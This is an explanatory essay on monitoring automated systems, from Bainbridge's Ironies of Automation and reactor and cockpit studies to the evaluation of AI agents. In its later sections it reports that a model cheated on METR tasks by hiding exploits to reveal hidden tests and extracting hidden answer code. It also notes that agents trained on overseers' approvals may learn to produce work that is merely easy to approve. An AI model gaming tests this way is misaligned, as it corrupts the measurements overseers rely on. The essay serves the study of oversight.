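# Monitoring automated systems when the checker does not know what correct behaviour looks like

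## What does a monitor need in order to call behaviour wrong?

Automated systems run chemical plants, fly airliners for most of a journey and, more recently, write software and operate other computer programs. In most of these settings a monitor, either a person or a second program, watches the system and judges whether it is working correctly. Even a perfectly attentive monitor can fail, because to call a temperature, a flight path or a piece of code wrong, it needs something to compare it with, and for long or complicated runs there is often nothing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in process-plant control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) and concluded that the human monitor had an "impossible task".

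### Fault detection as a comparison

Engineers define faults and errors by comparison with a reference. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an "unpermitted deviation" of some property of a system from its acceptable, usual or standard condition. It defines an error as the gap between a measured or computed value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one. Neither definition applies to a value on its own. Both allow some choice of reference, and the choice matters. If a plant has run badly for years, its usual condition is bad, and a monitor that uses that condition as its reference may miss the problem.

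Whatever the monitor compares observed behaviour with, in order to call it right or wrong, is the referent. For a process that changes as it goes along, the comparison has to happen moment by moment. The course of the process over time is its trajectory. Write $x(t)$ for the value of some variable at time $t$, such as the temperature in a reactor, and $r(t)$ for the value it ought to have at that time. The function $r$ is then a reference trajectory, a referent that gives the correct or normal value at each moment of a run. The deviation is

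$$e(t) = x(t) - r(t)$$

and the monitor reports a fault when $|e(t)| > \delta(t)$. Here $\delta(t)$ is the tolerance, the amount by which a value may differ from the referent and still count as acceptable. It can change during a run, just as $r(t)$ does.

Control theorists use the same quantities to steer a process. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) reviews controllers that plan ahead with a model of the plant. The controller receives a time-varying reference $r(t)$ and tries to keep the state close to it. If the reference changes unpredictably during operation, part of the controller's design may need to be recomputed. A monitor that still uses the old $r(t)$ will report a fault where there is none.

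The same temperature reading can be right or wrong depending on $r(t)$. Suppose a recipe requires heating a reactor steadily from 20 °C to 90 °C over an hour, with a tolerance of 5 degrees either way. At minute 60, a reading of 90 °C gives $e = 0$. At minute 30, the target is 55 °C, so the same reading gives $e = 35$, seven times the tolerance.

The minute matters because many industrial reactions give off heat. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which draws lessons from chemical accidents, explains that if the cooling fails partway through, the temperature rises in proportion to the amount of material that has not yet reacted. Suppose the reactor is at 90 °C and the full charge would heat itself by 150 degrees. With a tenth of the charge left at minute 60, the reactor would heat up to 105 °C. With four fifths left at minute 30, it would reach 210 °C, which may be hot enough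 to start a second reaction that decomposes the contents and releases still more heat.

Without $r(t)$, the monitor cannot compute $e(t)$. The thermometer still works and the tolerance is still 5 degrees, but the monitor has no expected temperature to compare with the reading. It can fall back on a fixed ceiling. A ceiling of 100 °C produces no alarm at minute 30 or minute 60. A ceiling of 80 °C catches the dangerous reading but also raises a false alarm in every good batch.

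On 8 April 1998, workers at the Morton International plant in Paterson, New Jersey, turned on the steam for a batch of fuel dye that they expected to take six to eight hours. Within 25 minutes the kettle had reached 212 °F (100 °C). The intended maximum was 300 °F (149 °C), so an alarm set at the maximum would not yet have gone off. The lead operator saw that the temperature was climbing too steeply. He cut the steam and turned on the cooling water, but the kettle blew off its hatch 13 minutes after the 100 °C reading, and the explosion and fire injured nine workers. The timings come from the US Chemical Safety Board's digest *Morton International Explosion*.

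The operator could judge the batch against his own sense of how fast it should warm up, but the plant had given him little else to go on. Its instructions were to raise the temperature in steps of 4 to 5 °F, but they did not specify how much steam to let in or for how long. According to the CSB's full investigation report, *Chemical Manufacturing Incident*, the temperature in several earlier batches had also risen faster than expected, passed the upper limit and eventually come back down, and managers did not investigate. Those batches could have served as warnings, but an operator could just as easily have concluded from them that a rapid rise ends safely.

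Temperatures below the required range can be dangerous too. *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction*, a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a batch that overheated while operators were adding an ingredient. They stopped the feed, cooled the batch to 25 °C, which was below the required range, and resumed feeding. Low temperatures slow most such reactions, so unreacted material can build up. By the end of the feed, the available cooling could no longer control the temperature, and the reactor exploded. A monitor that checked only for excess heat would have classified the cooled batch as safe.

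### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, then at University College London, presented a first version of her paper at a conference in Baden-Baden in September 1982 and published a revised version in *Automatica*, a control-engineering journal, in 1983. She wrote mainly about the process industries, with some examples from flight decks. In the plants she considered, automatic equipment handled some modes of operation while an operator watched, ready to take over or to call someone more experienced. She observed that designers might consider the operator unreliable and want to remove him, yet they left him every task they could not work out how to automate.

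The paper became one of the standard works on automation. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Barry Strauch, a retired accident investigator, found that 1,800 scholarly works had cited it by November 2016, compared with 564 for an influential 1980 paper on cockpit automation by Wiener and Curry. He attributes this to its brevity, its reach beyond aviation and perhaps a more receptive audience. Although accidents have become rarer, he considers the ironies unresolved because no developer can yet promise a system free of anomalies, so people will keep demanding a human operator.

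Bainbridge's section on monitoring begins by saying that people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, so automatic alarms have to do that part of the work. She then gives a separate argument, in two short paragraphs, that would hold even for an operator whose attention never lapsed. The version below fills in the steps she leaves unstated.

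1. The plant has an automatic controller because the controller does the job better than the operator. The operator must nevertheless monitor whether it is working.
2. In complex modes of operation, the monitor needs to know what the correct behaviour of the process is. Her example is the batch process, whose variables have to follow a particular trajectory in time.
3. (Unstated.) The current readings do not contain that knowledge, and an operator does not reliably pick it up by watching them.
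4. So the monitor needs "special training or special displays".
5. Where people can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster than a person can, takes more dimensions into account and applies more exact criteria.
6. (Unstated.) To check in real time that the computer is following its rules, a person would have to work through the same decisions at the same pace.
7. So no operator can make that check in real time. The operator can only judge at "some meta-level" whether the decisions are acceptable.
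8. If the plant uses the computer because human judgement is inadequate in this context, then (unstated) a human verdict on what is acceptable draws on the same inadequate judgement.
9. So the monitor has an impossible task.

Steps 2 to 4 and steps 5 to 7 describe different problems. In the batch example, the operator does not know $r(t)$. With a fully specified computer, the rules serve as the referent, but the operator cannot apply them fast enough. Training or a display might supply a missing $r(t)$, but neither will make a person calculate as fast as a computer.

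Steps 6 and 8 determine how much of the conclusion holds. Some work can be checked without redoing it, contrary to what step 6 assumes. For example, multiplying two numbers to confirm a factorisation is far easier than finding the factors. Step 7 is also limited to what can be done "in real time". An engineer can review the controller's log the next morning, which helps with the next batch but not with one that is already overheating.

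Step 8 applies only if people adopted the system because their own judgement was not good enough. In that case, the impossibility follows, and Bainbridge's question of whose decision to accept has no obvious answer. But companies also automate because a computer is cheaper, quicker, or does not get bored, and human judgement may then be good enough, given time. The impossibility therefore does not follow for automation in general.

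### What can serve as a referent

A monitor can get a standard of comparison from several sources. A reference trajectory is the most convenient one for a process that unfolds over time.

- A written specification fixes in advance the values or steps that a run must have, as Morton's procedures did with an operating range of 150 to 153 °C.
- Past good runs give a picture of normal behaviour, which is how *Real-time Monitoring of Functional Data* (2022) judges penicillin batches while they are still in progress.
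- A predictive model takes the inputs that the real system received and computes the output that a healthy system would give.
- Independent recomputation means that a second instrument, program or person works out the same quantity by a separate route.
- A final-outcome check tests the finished product, and in *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) it is the usual way to measure batch quality, by laboratory analysis after the batch has ended.
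- A relation that must hold links several measured quantities, so that the monitor can test whether they fit together.

A laboratory result can show that a batch is faulty but comes too late to save it, whereas a comparison made during the run can reveal a fault while there may still be time to correct it.

A relation is the least familiar of them, and it allows a monitor to do without any fixed $r(t)$. Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, work through a system with input $u$ and output $y$ that obeys $\dot{y} + y = u$ when it is healthy, where $\dot{y}$ is the rate at which $y$ changes. Moving everything to one side gives a residual, a signal that indicates faults:

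$$\rho = \dot{y} + y - u$$

In a healthy system, $\rho$ is zero whatever the input does. If the input stays at 1 and the output starts at 0, the output follows $y = 1 - e^{-t}$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. After one unit of time, the output is about 0.63 and is rising at a rate of about 0.37, so $\rho = 0.63 + 0.37 - 1 = 0$. If the sensor then starts to read 0.2 too high and stays there, the measured rate of change soon returns to its true value and $\rho$ settles at 0.2. The monitor does not need to be given the expected output of 0.63 in advance. Many different trajectories satisfy the equation, and all of them count as healthy.

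Sheikhi and colleagues say that, in the absence of noise, a good residual must stay at zero under natural disturbances as long as there is no fault, and that a fault must move it away from zero regardless of disturbances. Building a residual this way requires knowing the system's equation. When no model exists, the designer has to rely on data, often from past runs.

A further limit of the residual bears directly on Bainbridge's operator. The residual tests only whether the output fits the input, so if the controller commands the wrong input and the plant responds as it should, $\rho$ stays at zero. The check can reveal a broken sensor or a leaking valve, but not a bad decision by the controller.

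### Why an AI agent's run comes without a reference trajectory

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a search engine, a code editor or an airline's booking system. Its trajectory is the sequence of its actions and what it observed after each. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), Anthropic's guide to testing agents, describes how mistakes can spread and compound because agents change their surroundings and adapt to intermediate results.

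The reactor recipe calls for 55 °C at minute 30, but there is no equivalent target for the thirtieth action of an agent repairing a program. The right action depends on what the earlier ones turned up, and the same agent behaves differently from one attempt to the next. One run may begin with the failing test and another with a search for the error message, and by the thirtieth action the two may be in different files, both making good progress.

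Test designers have tried to write down an $r(t)$ anyway, as a list of tool calls that the agent must make in order. Anthropic found such tests too rigid, because agents regularly reach valid solutions by routes the designers did not anticipate. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends strict checks for a particular step only on simple tasks with one best solution, and looser checks of the outcome on complex tasks.

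A monitor that checks outcomes again needs a tolerance, meaning how far an answer may differ from the expected one. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found several defects in the test, including that the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After the test was repaired and the model was run with less restrictive software around it, the score was 95%. Anthropic does not separate the effects of these changes, so it is unclear how much the tolerance contributed, but a large part of the apparent failure was not due to the model.

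The choice of referent can also reverse the verdict on the same trajectory. In a test about booking a flight, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy it had to follow. It failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. An airline might well count it as a failure too.

Test designers can write success criteria in advance and prepare a solution known to be correct. Once an agent is in use, people give it tasks that nobody has solved beforehand, and Anthropic lists the lack of ground truth for grading among the drawbacks of monitoring live systems. A person reviewing such a run is much like an operator watching a batch without the recipe. Bainbridge's computer followed rules that someone had specified, so a fast enough checker could in principle have recomputed its decisions and found any errors. An agent's decisions come from a trained model, and for most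 of them nobody has written a rule that a checker could apply.

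## Why is a complex run hard to judge even for an attentive person?

A batch reactor with a written recipe is easy to judge because the monitor can look up what the temperature should be. In longer and more complicated runs, the monitor loses that advantage in several ways, all of which can occur in the same run.

### How a run loses its referent

The right value can depend on earlier events as well as on the time. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. Slides by SA Technologies, the firm of the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, list a possible confusion over the automation's mode. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, which at a ground speed of 140 knots is only about 820 feet per minute. A monitor had to know which mode the crew had selected to tell whether the digits 33 were harmless or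 disastrous.

Work by AI agents depends on history in the same way. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

Many different runs can also be acceptable, and a monitor cannot simply average them into a standard. Suppose an airliner can safely pass a storm 40 miles to the north or 40 miles to the south. The average of the two routes goes through the storm. A monitor that used this average as $r(t)$, with a tolerance of 5 miles, would report a fault on both safe routes and approve a flight through the storm. Widening the tolerance to 40 miles would admit both safe routes, but it would still admit routes through the storm.

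Bainbridge faced this problem when she considered computers that catch operators' mistakes. For tasks that don't require a specific sequence of actions, she recommended checking the effects of the actions, because this assumes nothing about the operator's strategy. This restores a standard for the monitor to check against, but only once an action has had an effect.

An error may not have a visible effect until much later. If an aircraft's heading is half a degree off and the monitor allows 2 nautical miles of sideways error, the aircraft will fly about 229 nautical miles before it exceeds that limit, which takes nearly half an hour at 480 knots. The aircraft's monitor at least has a planned route to compare with. If an agent misreads a requirement in its fifth action, it may spend the next fifty actions writing code and tests that all agree with the misreading, so each step looks right given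 the steps before it.

According to a simulator study that Bainbridge cites, people who control a process by hand often see the results of their actions within seconds, soon enough to correct their own errors. She contrasts this with reports of people who made the same types of error when setting up and monitoring automatic equipment but did not get adequate feedback.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by counteracting the change it causes in a variable, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge calls this camouflage. Suppose a reaction gives off 50 kW of heat and a clean cooling system can remove 100 kW with its valve fully open. As deposits gradually block the cooling pipes, the controller opens the valve further to hold the temperature.

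| Cooling capacity left | Valve opening | Heat removed | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 50% | 50 kW | on target |
| 80 kW | 63% | 50 kW | on target |
| 60 kW | 83% | 50 kW | on target |
| 50 kW | 100% | 50 kW | on target |
| 40 kW | 100% | 40 kW | rising |

The system loses half of its cooling capacity while the temperature deviation $e(t)$ stays at zero, because the controller compensates by opening the valve further. By the time the temperature reading changes, the valve is already fully open.

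Bainbridge concluded that the automatic equipment should also watch for unusual movement in the variables, and that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Engineers of the time considered it a human strength that performance degrades gradually under strain, but she thought designers should not copy this in computers because it makes failures harder to notice. Watching the valve would help in the example above, but the monitor would need a normal opening for comparison. An opening of 63% is suspicious only when compared with the 50% that this stage of the batch normally needs, and in a real batch the normal opening changes as the reaction proceeds.

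In other cases, nobody has fully specified the goal. METR built its software tasks to have clear success criteria that a program can score, and it points out that most jobs lack such criteria. In follow-up work, it found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their output as a whole instead of by algorithm. METR later asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The standard for success in that test was an expert's opinion of the finished design, which a monitor watching the work in progress would have had to guess.

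### What a person outside the control loop lacks

Someone who controls a plant by hand can cope with much of this difficulty by keeping a running picture of the process in mind, which supplies the history that a single reading leaves out. Bainbridge describes this picture as the results of predictions and decisions that will be useful later, as distinct from raw readings. It takes time to build, so manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

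An operator who only watches an automatic controller has less reason to make those predictions, and when something goes wrong quickly there is no half hour to catch up. Bainbridge describes the result as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone in control can do. Skills that fade through disuse make this worse, but even an operator with fresh skills would lack an up-to-date understanding of the process.

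Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions using coded expert knowledge, and then having the system fail. People made decisions more slowly after the failure, and the slowdown was associated with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what was going on. The loss depended heavily on how much control people had kept while working with the system. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

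Their result supports Bainbridge's account of the running picture, but they measured how fast people decided after the automation had failed. The result is therefore better evidence about taking over than about noticing a subtle fault.

Automation does not always reduce understanding. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions. In emergencies involving the aircraft itself, pilots with an autopilot reported more planning. Johannsen and Rouse suggested that the autopilot freed the pilots to think about other things. The effect of automation on understanding may depend on whether people use the freed time to think about the process.

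Airline pilots are a useful test because they are experienced and have instruments that show what the automation is doing. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, had 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a one-hour scenario in a full-mission simulator, including difficult events involving the automation. The researchers tracked the pilots' eye movements, recorded their behaviour and examined their internal models (their learned expectations of how the system behaves).

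The pilots watched basic flight parameters, such as speed and altitude, much more than the indications of how the automation was configured. They often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves or to notice when the automation changed mode. In other cases they did not process a mode indication deeply enough to understand what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour. Sarter and her co-authors attributed the problems partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge of complex modes and partly to how little the automation showed of its workings.

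The scenario was deliberately challenging, so the study's results can't be used to estimate how often pilots miss mode changes on ordinary flights. But the study shows that a person can have the correct information on a display and still lack a usable standard for judging it. To judge a mode change, a pilot must know both which mode should be active and what the aircraft will do next in that mode.

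### Attention and knowledge fail separately

Boredom explains only part of this difficulty. Attention fades when little happens, and Bainbridge adds that operators will not monitor equipment effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log is a classic countermeasure, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms work better, although someone has to notice when the alarm system breaks.

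Measures that improve attention do not teach a checker what correct behaviour looks like. A rested, motivated newcomer who does not know the reactor recipe would see a dangerous reading clearly and not recognise it as dangerous. An experienced operator who knows the recipe may still miss the reading through inattention, and shorter shifts would help only that operator.

In nuclear plants, too, attention is not always the main difficulty in monitoring. In *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) studied operators during normal operation at two plants with different control-room interfaces. They found that operators had to pick out and pursue the relevant findings against a noisy background, whereas monitoring is usually pictured as waiting for a faint signal against a quiet one.

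The operators dealt with the noise by making important information more prominent, reducing meaningless changes, creating information that the interface did not provide and offloading some of their mental work onto it. They used their knowledge of the plant to decide where to look. For example, an operator who knows that a pump is out of service expects zero flow through it and should question any flow at all. The operator has in effect worked out a local referent, or standard for comparison, from the plant's condition that day.

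This is the best evidence so far against reading Bainbridge too pessimistically, since skilled people can build part of the missing standard for themselves. But Mumaw and colleagues' field studies of how operators monitor did not measure what share of faults they catch. The plant's physics also stayed the same from one shift to the next, so what the operators had already learned still applied.

### Careful reviewers, three answers

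Even a team with weeks to study finished runs may lack an agreed standard for judging them. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports three very different results from the same test runs of an OpenAI model.

METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It does not tell us how long the model can work alone. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve, which one can write as

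$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

$t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the time horizon, the value of $t$ at which the probability of success is one half, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found it close to true except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises.

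METR has to decide which runs succeeded before it fits the curve. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then check them. A full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain what happened with GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of $h$ depended on how METR counted such runs.

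| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how METR counts the runs in which it cheats. Suppose that in six runs of a 20-hour task, the model succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 67% if it discards them and 83% if it counts them as successes. If the model cheats in all six runs, discarding them leaves no data. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way.

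A run in which the model cheated can be counted as a failure, counted as a success, or discarded, and each choice can misrepresent the model's ability. Counting it as a failure is reasonable because the model did not complete the task as set, but this may understate its ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability that the task was not meant to measure. Discarding it will make the model look too capable if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, because the remaining runs will mostly be on easier tasks.

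The choice of how to count cheating changed the time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20. By comparison, METR's recent correction of a mistake in its statistical model lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026).

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it used. Two of the three estimates are above that limit, as is much of the interval around the lowest. The human times are also uncertain, because only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the suite introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) had measured human times.

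METR called none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgment may well be right, but it relies on evidence supplied partly by the developer instead of METR's own measurement. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

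In August 2026, METR's published list of time horizons still had no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's policy is to publish a figure for a public model once it has one it is confident in. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of METR evaluations, using an updated suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks extend the range of the scale, but they do not settle how to count a run that reaches the right answer by a forbidden method.

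## Can training teach a person what correct behaviour looks like?

Training could not have taught METR's reviewers how to count a run in which the model cheated, because nobody had decided on a rule. A reactor recipe, however, specifies what the temperature should be at each minute, so an operator might learn those temperatures through the special training that Bainbridge suggested.

### What the monitor has to learn

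An operator who memorises the recipe knows $r(t)$ for a normal batch, but this is less useful when a batch runs late. If someone turns on the steam ten minutes late for the batch that should heat steadily from 20 °C to 90 °C in an hour, the reactor will be at about 43 °C at minute 30 instead of 55 °C. The gap is more than twice the tolerance of 5 degrees, although the plant is healthy.

An experienced operator would see that the temperature is rising by a little over 1 degree a minute, as it should with the steam on. This operator uses an internal model of the plant to predict its next state from the present one. In symbols,

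$$\hat{x}(t+\Delta) = f\big(x(t), u(t)\big)$$

where $x(t)$ is the present state, $u(t)$ is the setting of the controls, $f$ is the internal model and $\hat{x}$ is the value the operator expects after a short time $\Delta$. With the reactor at 43 °C and the steam on, the operator expects about 49 °C five minutes later. A reading of 60 °C would be alarming. It would also be almost exactly what the recipe gives for minute 35, so a monitor who knew only the recipe would find it reassuring.

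Bainbridge thought that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked. Operators who teach themselves to run a plant form propositions about how the process might behave, and they derive strategies to try from them. People who hear the same propositions in a classroom, without suitable exercises, will probably not understand much, because they have no framework that makes the material meaningful. They will not remember much either, because they have not linked it to the moments in the job when they would need it. How easily people recall something also depends on how often they use it, and her example is a school subject that the reader passed an examination in and then forgot about. She argues from general psychology here and cites no experiment that compared classroom teaching with practice.

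Someone who monitors a reliable plant rarely uses their knowledge of correct behaviour and gets little feedback on it. When Bainbridge was writing, former manual operators monitored many of the automated plants, and she reports a concern that the plants relied on skills that later generations of operators would not have.

Lack of practice also makes the plant's behaviour harder to interpret. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, whereas an unpractised one makes it swing back and forth around the target. If the process swings after out-of-practice operators take over, they will struggle to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy control.

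### Pictures, simulators and unknown faults

Bainbridge, citing work by Duncan and Shepherd, says that simple pictures are enough to train people to detect some kinds of fault. This holds only if the fault is visible once the control panel has settled and the operator can wait until then. For example, a trainee could learn from a picture how far open a cooling valve should normally settle.

When a fault shows only as a change over time, trainees need a dynamic simulator, in which the readings move as they would in the real plant. At Morton, for example, the warning sign was how quickly the kettle reached 100 °C, so a picture of the thermometer at that temperature would have looked the same as in a good batch.

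Such a simulator can be cheap, because Bainbridge says a very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process and only accurate, fast reactions require high fidelity. She also suggests letting operators control the real plant by hand for a short time in each shift, though she expects some readers to laugh at the idea. Operators might welcome it, since she knew of an automated plant where they switched the process to manual during the night shift unless management was present.

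A trainer can simulate a rare event that the trainee has never met, but not a fault that nobody has thought of. Some faults can be foreseen, but nobody knows how the plant would respond to them. Bainbridge concludes that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies and give operators practice in solving problems from the information available. She finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence, since written procedures cannot cover every possibility.

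This limit matters more for diagnosing a fault than for noticing one. Someone who knows how the plant normally behaves can notice that something is wrong without having seen that particular fault before, just as a residual can move away from zero for a reason no engineer listed. Practice on the normal process should therefore also help operators notice unknown faults, as long as those faults affect something they can see.

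Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Their operators rarely need to intervene, so they get almost no practice from daily work.

### Does controlling a system teach people to watch it?

If people build internal models through use and feedback, those who have controlled a system should later be better at monitoring it than those who have only watched it. Kessel and Wickens (1982) tested this with 18 people in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*. Their earlier conference paper, *The Internal Model*, appears to report the same experiment and describes the method in detail.

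Each participant saw a target wandering across a screen and a cursor following it. In manual mode they steered the cursor with a joystick, and in automatic mode they watched a simulated autopilot steer it. Now and then the cursor began to respond differently to steering, and they had to press a trigger when they noticed the change.

Leaving out random disturbances, the cursor's speed $v$ depended on the steering input $u$ roughly as

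$$v(t) = (1-\alpha)\,u(t) + \alpha\int_0^t u(s)\,ds$$

Normally $\alpha$ was 0.3, and a failure raised it to 0.9. Suppose a participant holds the stick at 1 for one second and then lets go. Normally the cursor starts at a speed of 0.7 and keeps moving at 0.3 after the release. After a failure, it starts at 0.1 and keeps moving at 0.9. The researchers introduced failures only when the cursor was close to the target, so that it would not visibly jump. Participants therefore had to detect a failure by noticing that the cursor did not move as they expected, so the task tests their internal model fairly directly.

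The experiment ran for six days. One group controlled the cursor for three days and then watched it for three, a second group did the reverse, and a third watched throughout. Boredom can't explain much of the result, because each trial lasted only 150 seconds and contained four to six failures.

In the first half, the people who controlled the cursor detected failures faster and more accurately than the people who watched. After the switch, people who had first controlled the cursor were better at watching than people who were watching for the first time, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The group that watched throughout got no reliable benefit from its first three days, which counts against the idea that the improvement came merely from getting used to the equipment. People who had first watched had an early lead over beginners when they began to control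 the cursor, but it had gone by the second day of testing.

This is good evidence that practice at controlling a system can teach something that watching it does not. But the experiment was small, with about six people in each group, and the task was simple. Everyone had already seen demonstrations of the one kind of failure they had to detect.

Kessel and Wickens thought that the feel of the stick helped people in manual mode. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes a follow-up in which they compared a joystick that resisted movement with one that did not. Contrary to their expectation, people did no worse without the resistance. Another advantage of manual control that Kessel and Wickens list is that a person can test a hunch by moving the stick, while someone who is only watching has to wait for the autopilot to make a revealing move.

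### When watching works better

*Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (Ephrath and Young, 1981) found conflicting results across tasks. *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (van den Eijkel, 2023), a thesis on the same problem, describes the experiments. In the first, which used a simple tracking task, people in control noticed a change in about 1 second, and people who watched took three to five times as long. A third group believed they were in control but were seeing a replay of someone else's errors. They took only about 50% longer than the real controllers, so much of the controllers' advantage in this experiment seems to have come from being engaged in the task.

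The results of a second experiment suggest the opposite. This time the same people did all three versions, and in the deceptive one the replay took over from them 2 seconds before the change. When they were really in control, they reported the change within 1 second in about 70% of runs. With the replay, they needed 3 to 5 seconds to reach the same share, no better than when they only watched. Here the advantage of being in control seems to have depended on real feedback from their own actions.

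Ephrath and Young then had people fly an instrument approach from 12 miles out in a mock-up of a Boeing cockpit. The autopilot controlled both the lateral and pitch axes, only one of them, or neither. In this task the monitors did better, and people missed failures only in an axis under manual control.

*Detection by Pilots of System Failures during Instrument Landings* (Ephrath and Curry, 1977) had already reported the initial findings from this work, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. According to Gawron, the participants were 15 professional pilots. Ephrath and Curry's abstract clearly states that workload was lowest when the pilot only monitored and highest when the pilot was flying, although Gawron's review reports the opposite.

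The pilots who flew by hand were also handicapped by the flight director, a marker on the main display that shows what attitude to fly. In these failures its guidance was wrong, so a pilot who followed it accurately would have seen the aircraft's attitude match the marker while the aircraft drifted away from the runway. To notice the failure, the pilot had to check the guidance against other instruments, and flying by hand left less time for that.

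The engineer William Rouse proposed that controlling a system helps people detect failures if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use those cues, and that otherwise it only adds work. Gawron finds this a plausible way to reconcile the results. In the tracking tasks, the cues came directly from steering, whereas in the cockpit they were spread over several instruments.

The landing results do little to weaken the case for hands-on training. They compare people currently flying with people currently watching, all of whom already knew how to fly. Only the switch between groups in Kessel and Wickens's experiment tests what earlier practice adds when everyone is watching. A pilot may therefore do best to learn by flying manually and then leave the autopilot on during a busy approach.

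Van den Eijkel's experiment shows that experienced pilots can miss a fault if they don't know where to look. He had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated twin-propeller aircraft through a gradual engine failure and a build-up of ice, each once by hand and once on autopilot. They detected the engine failure after about 20 seconds either way. They took longer to notice the ice, averaging 70 seconds when flying by hand and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

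The ice made the nose tend to rise, and the autopilot hid this by pushing the control column steadily forward. After 92 seconds the column could go no further and the aircraft pitched up. Eight of the 20 pilots noticed nothing before then. Of the 13 who had their hands on the column, 11 detected the problem in time, compared with one of the other seven. The pilots chose where to keep their hands, so the more watchful ones may have been more likely to hold the column.

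Van den Eijkel points out that official guidance and the operating manual for a similar aircraft warn that the autopilot may mask tactile cues in icing. Neither explains what the cues are or how pilots should monitor the aircraft if they leave the autopilot on. Training could show pilots how the column normally moves and how it moves as ice builds up. His results suggest that such training would be worthwhile, but he did not test it.

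### Training people to oversee AI agents

A person who oversees an AI agent that writes software needs to know what good software looks like and where that agent tends to go wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them.

They reason that an overseer needs skill in the task, critical judgement and an understanding of what the agent has done so far. When the agent does the work, people practise these abilities less, so the abilities fade. Beginners who delegate from the start may never acquire them. Overseers then fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. If a developer trains the next agent using overseers' approvals as a sign of success, that agent may learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

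The evidence for this is suggestive, but most of it concerns something other than overseeing agents.

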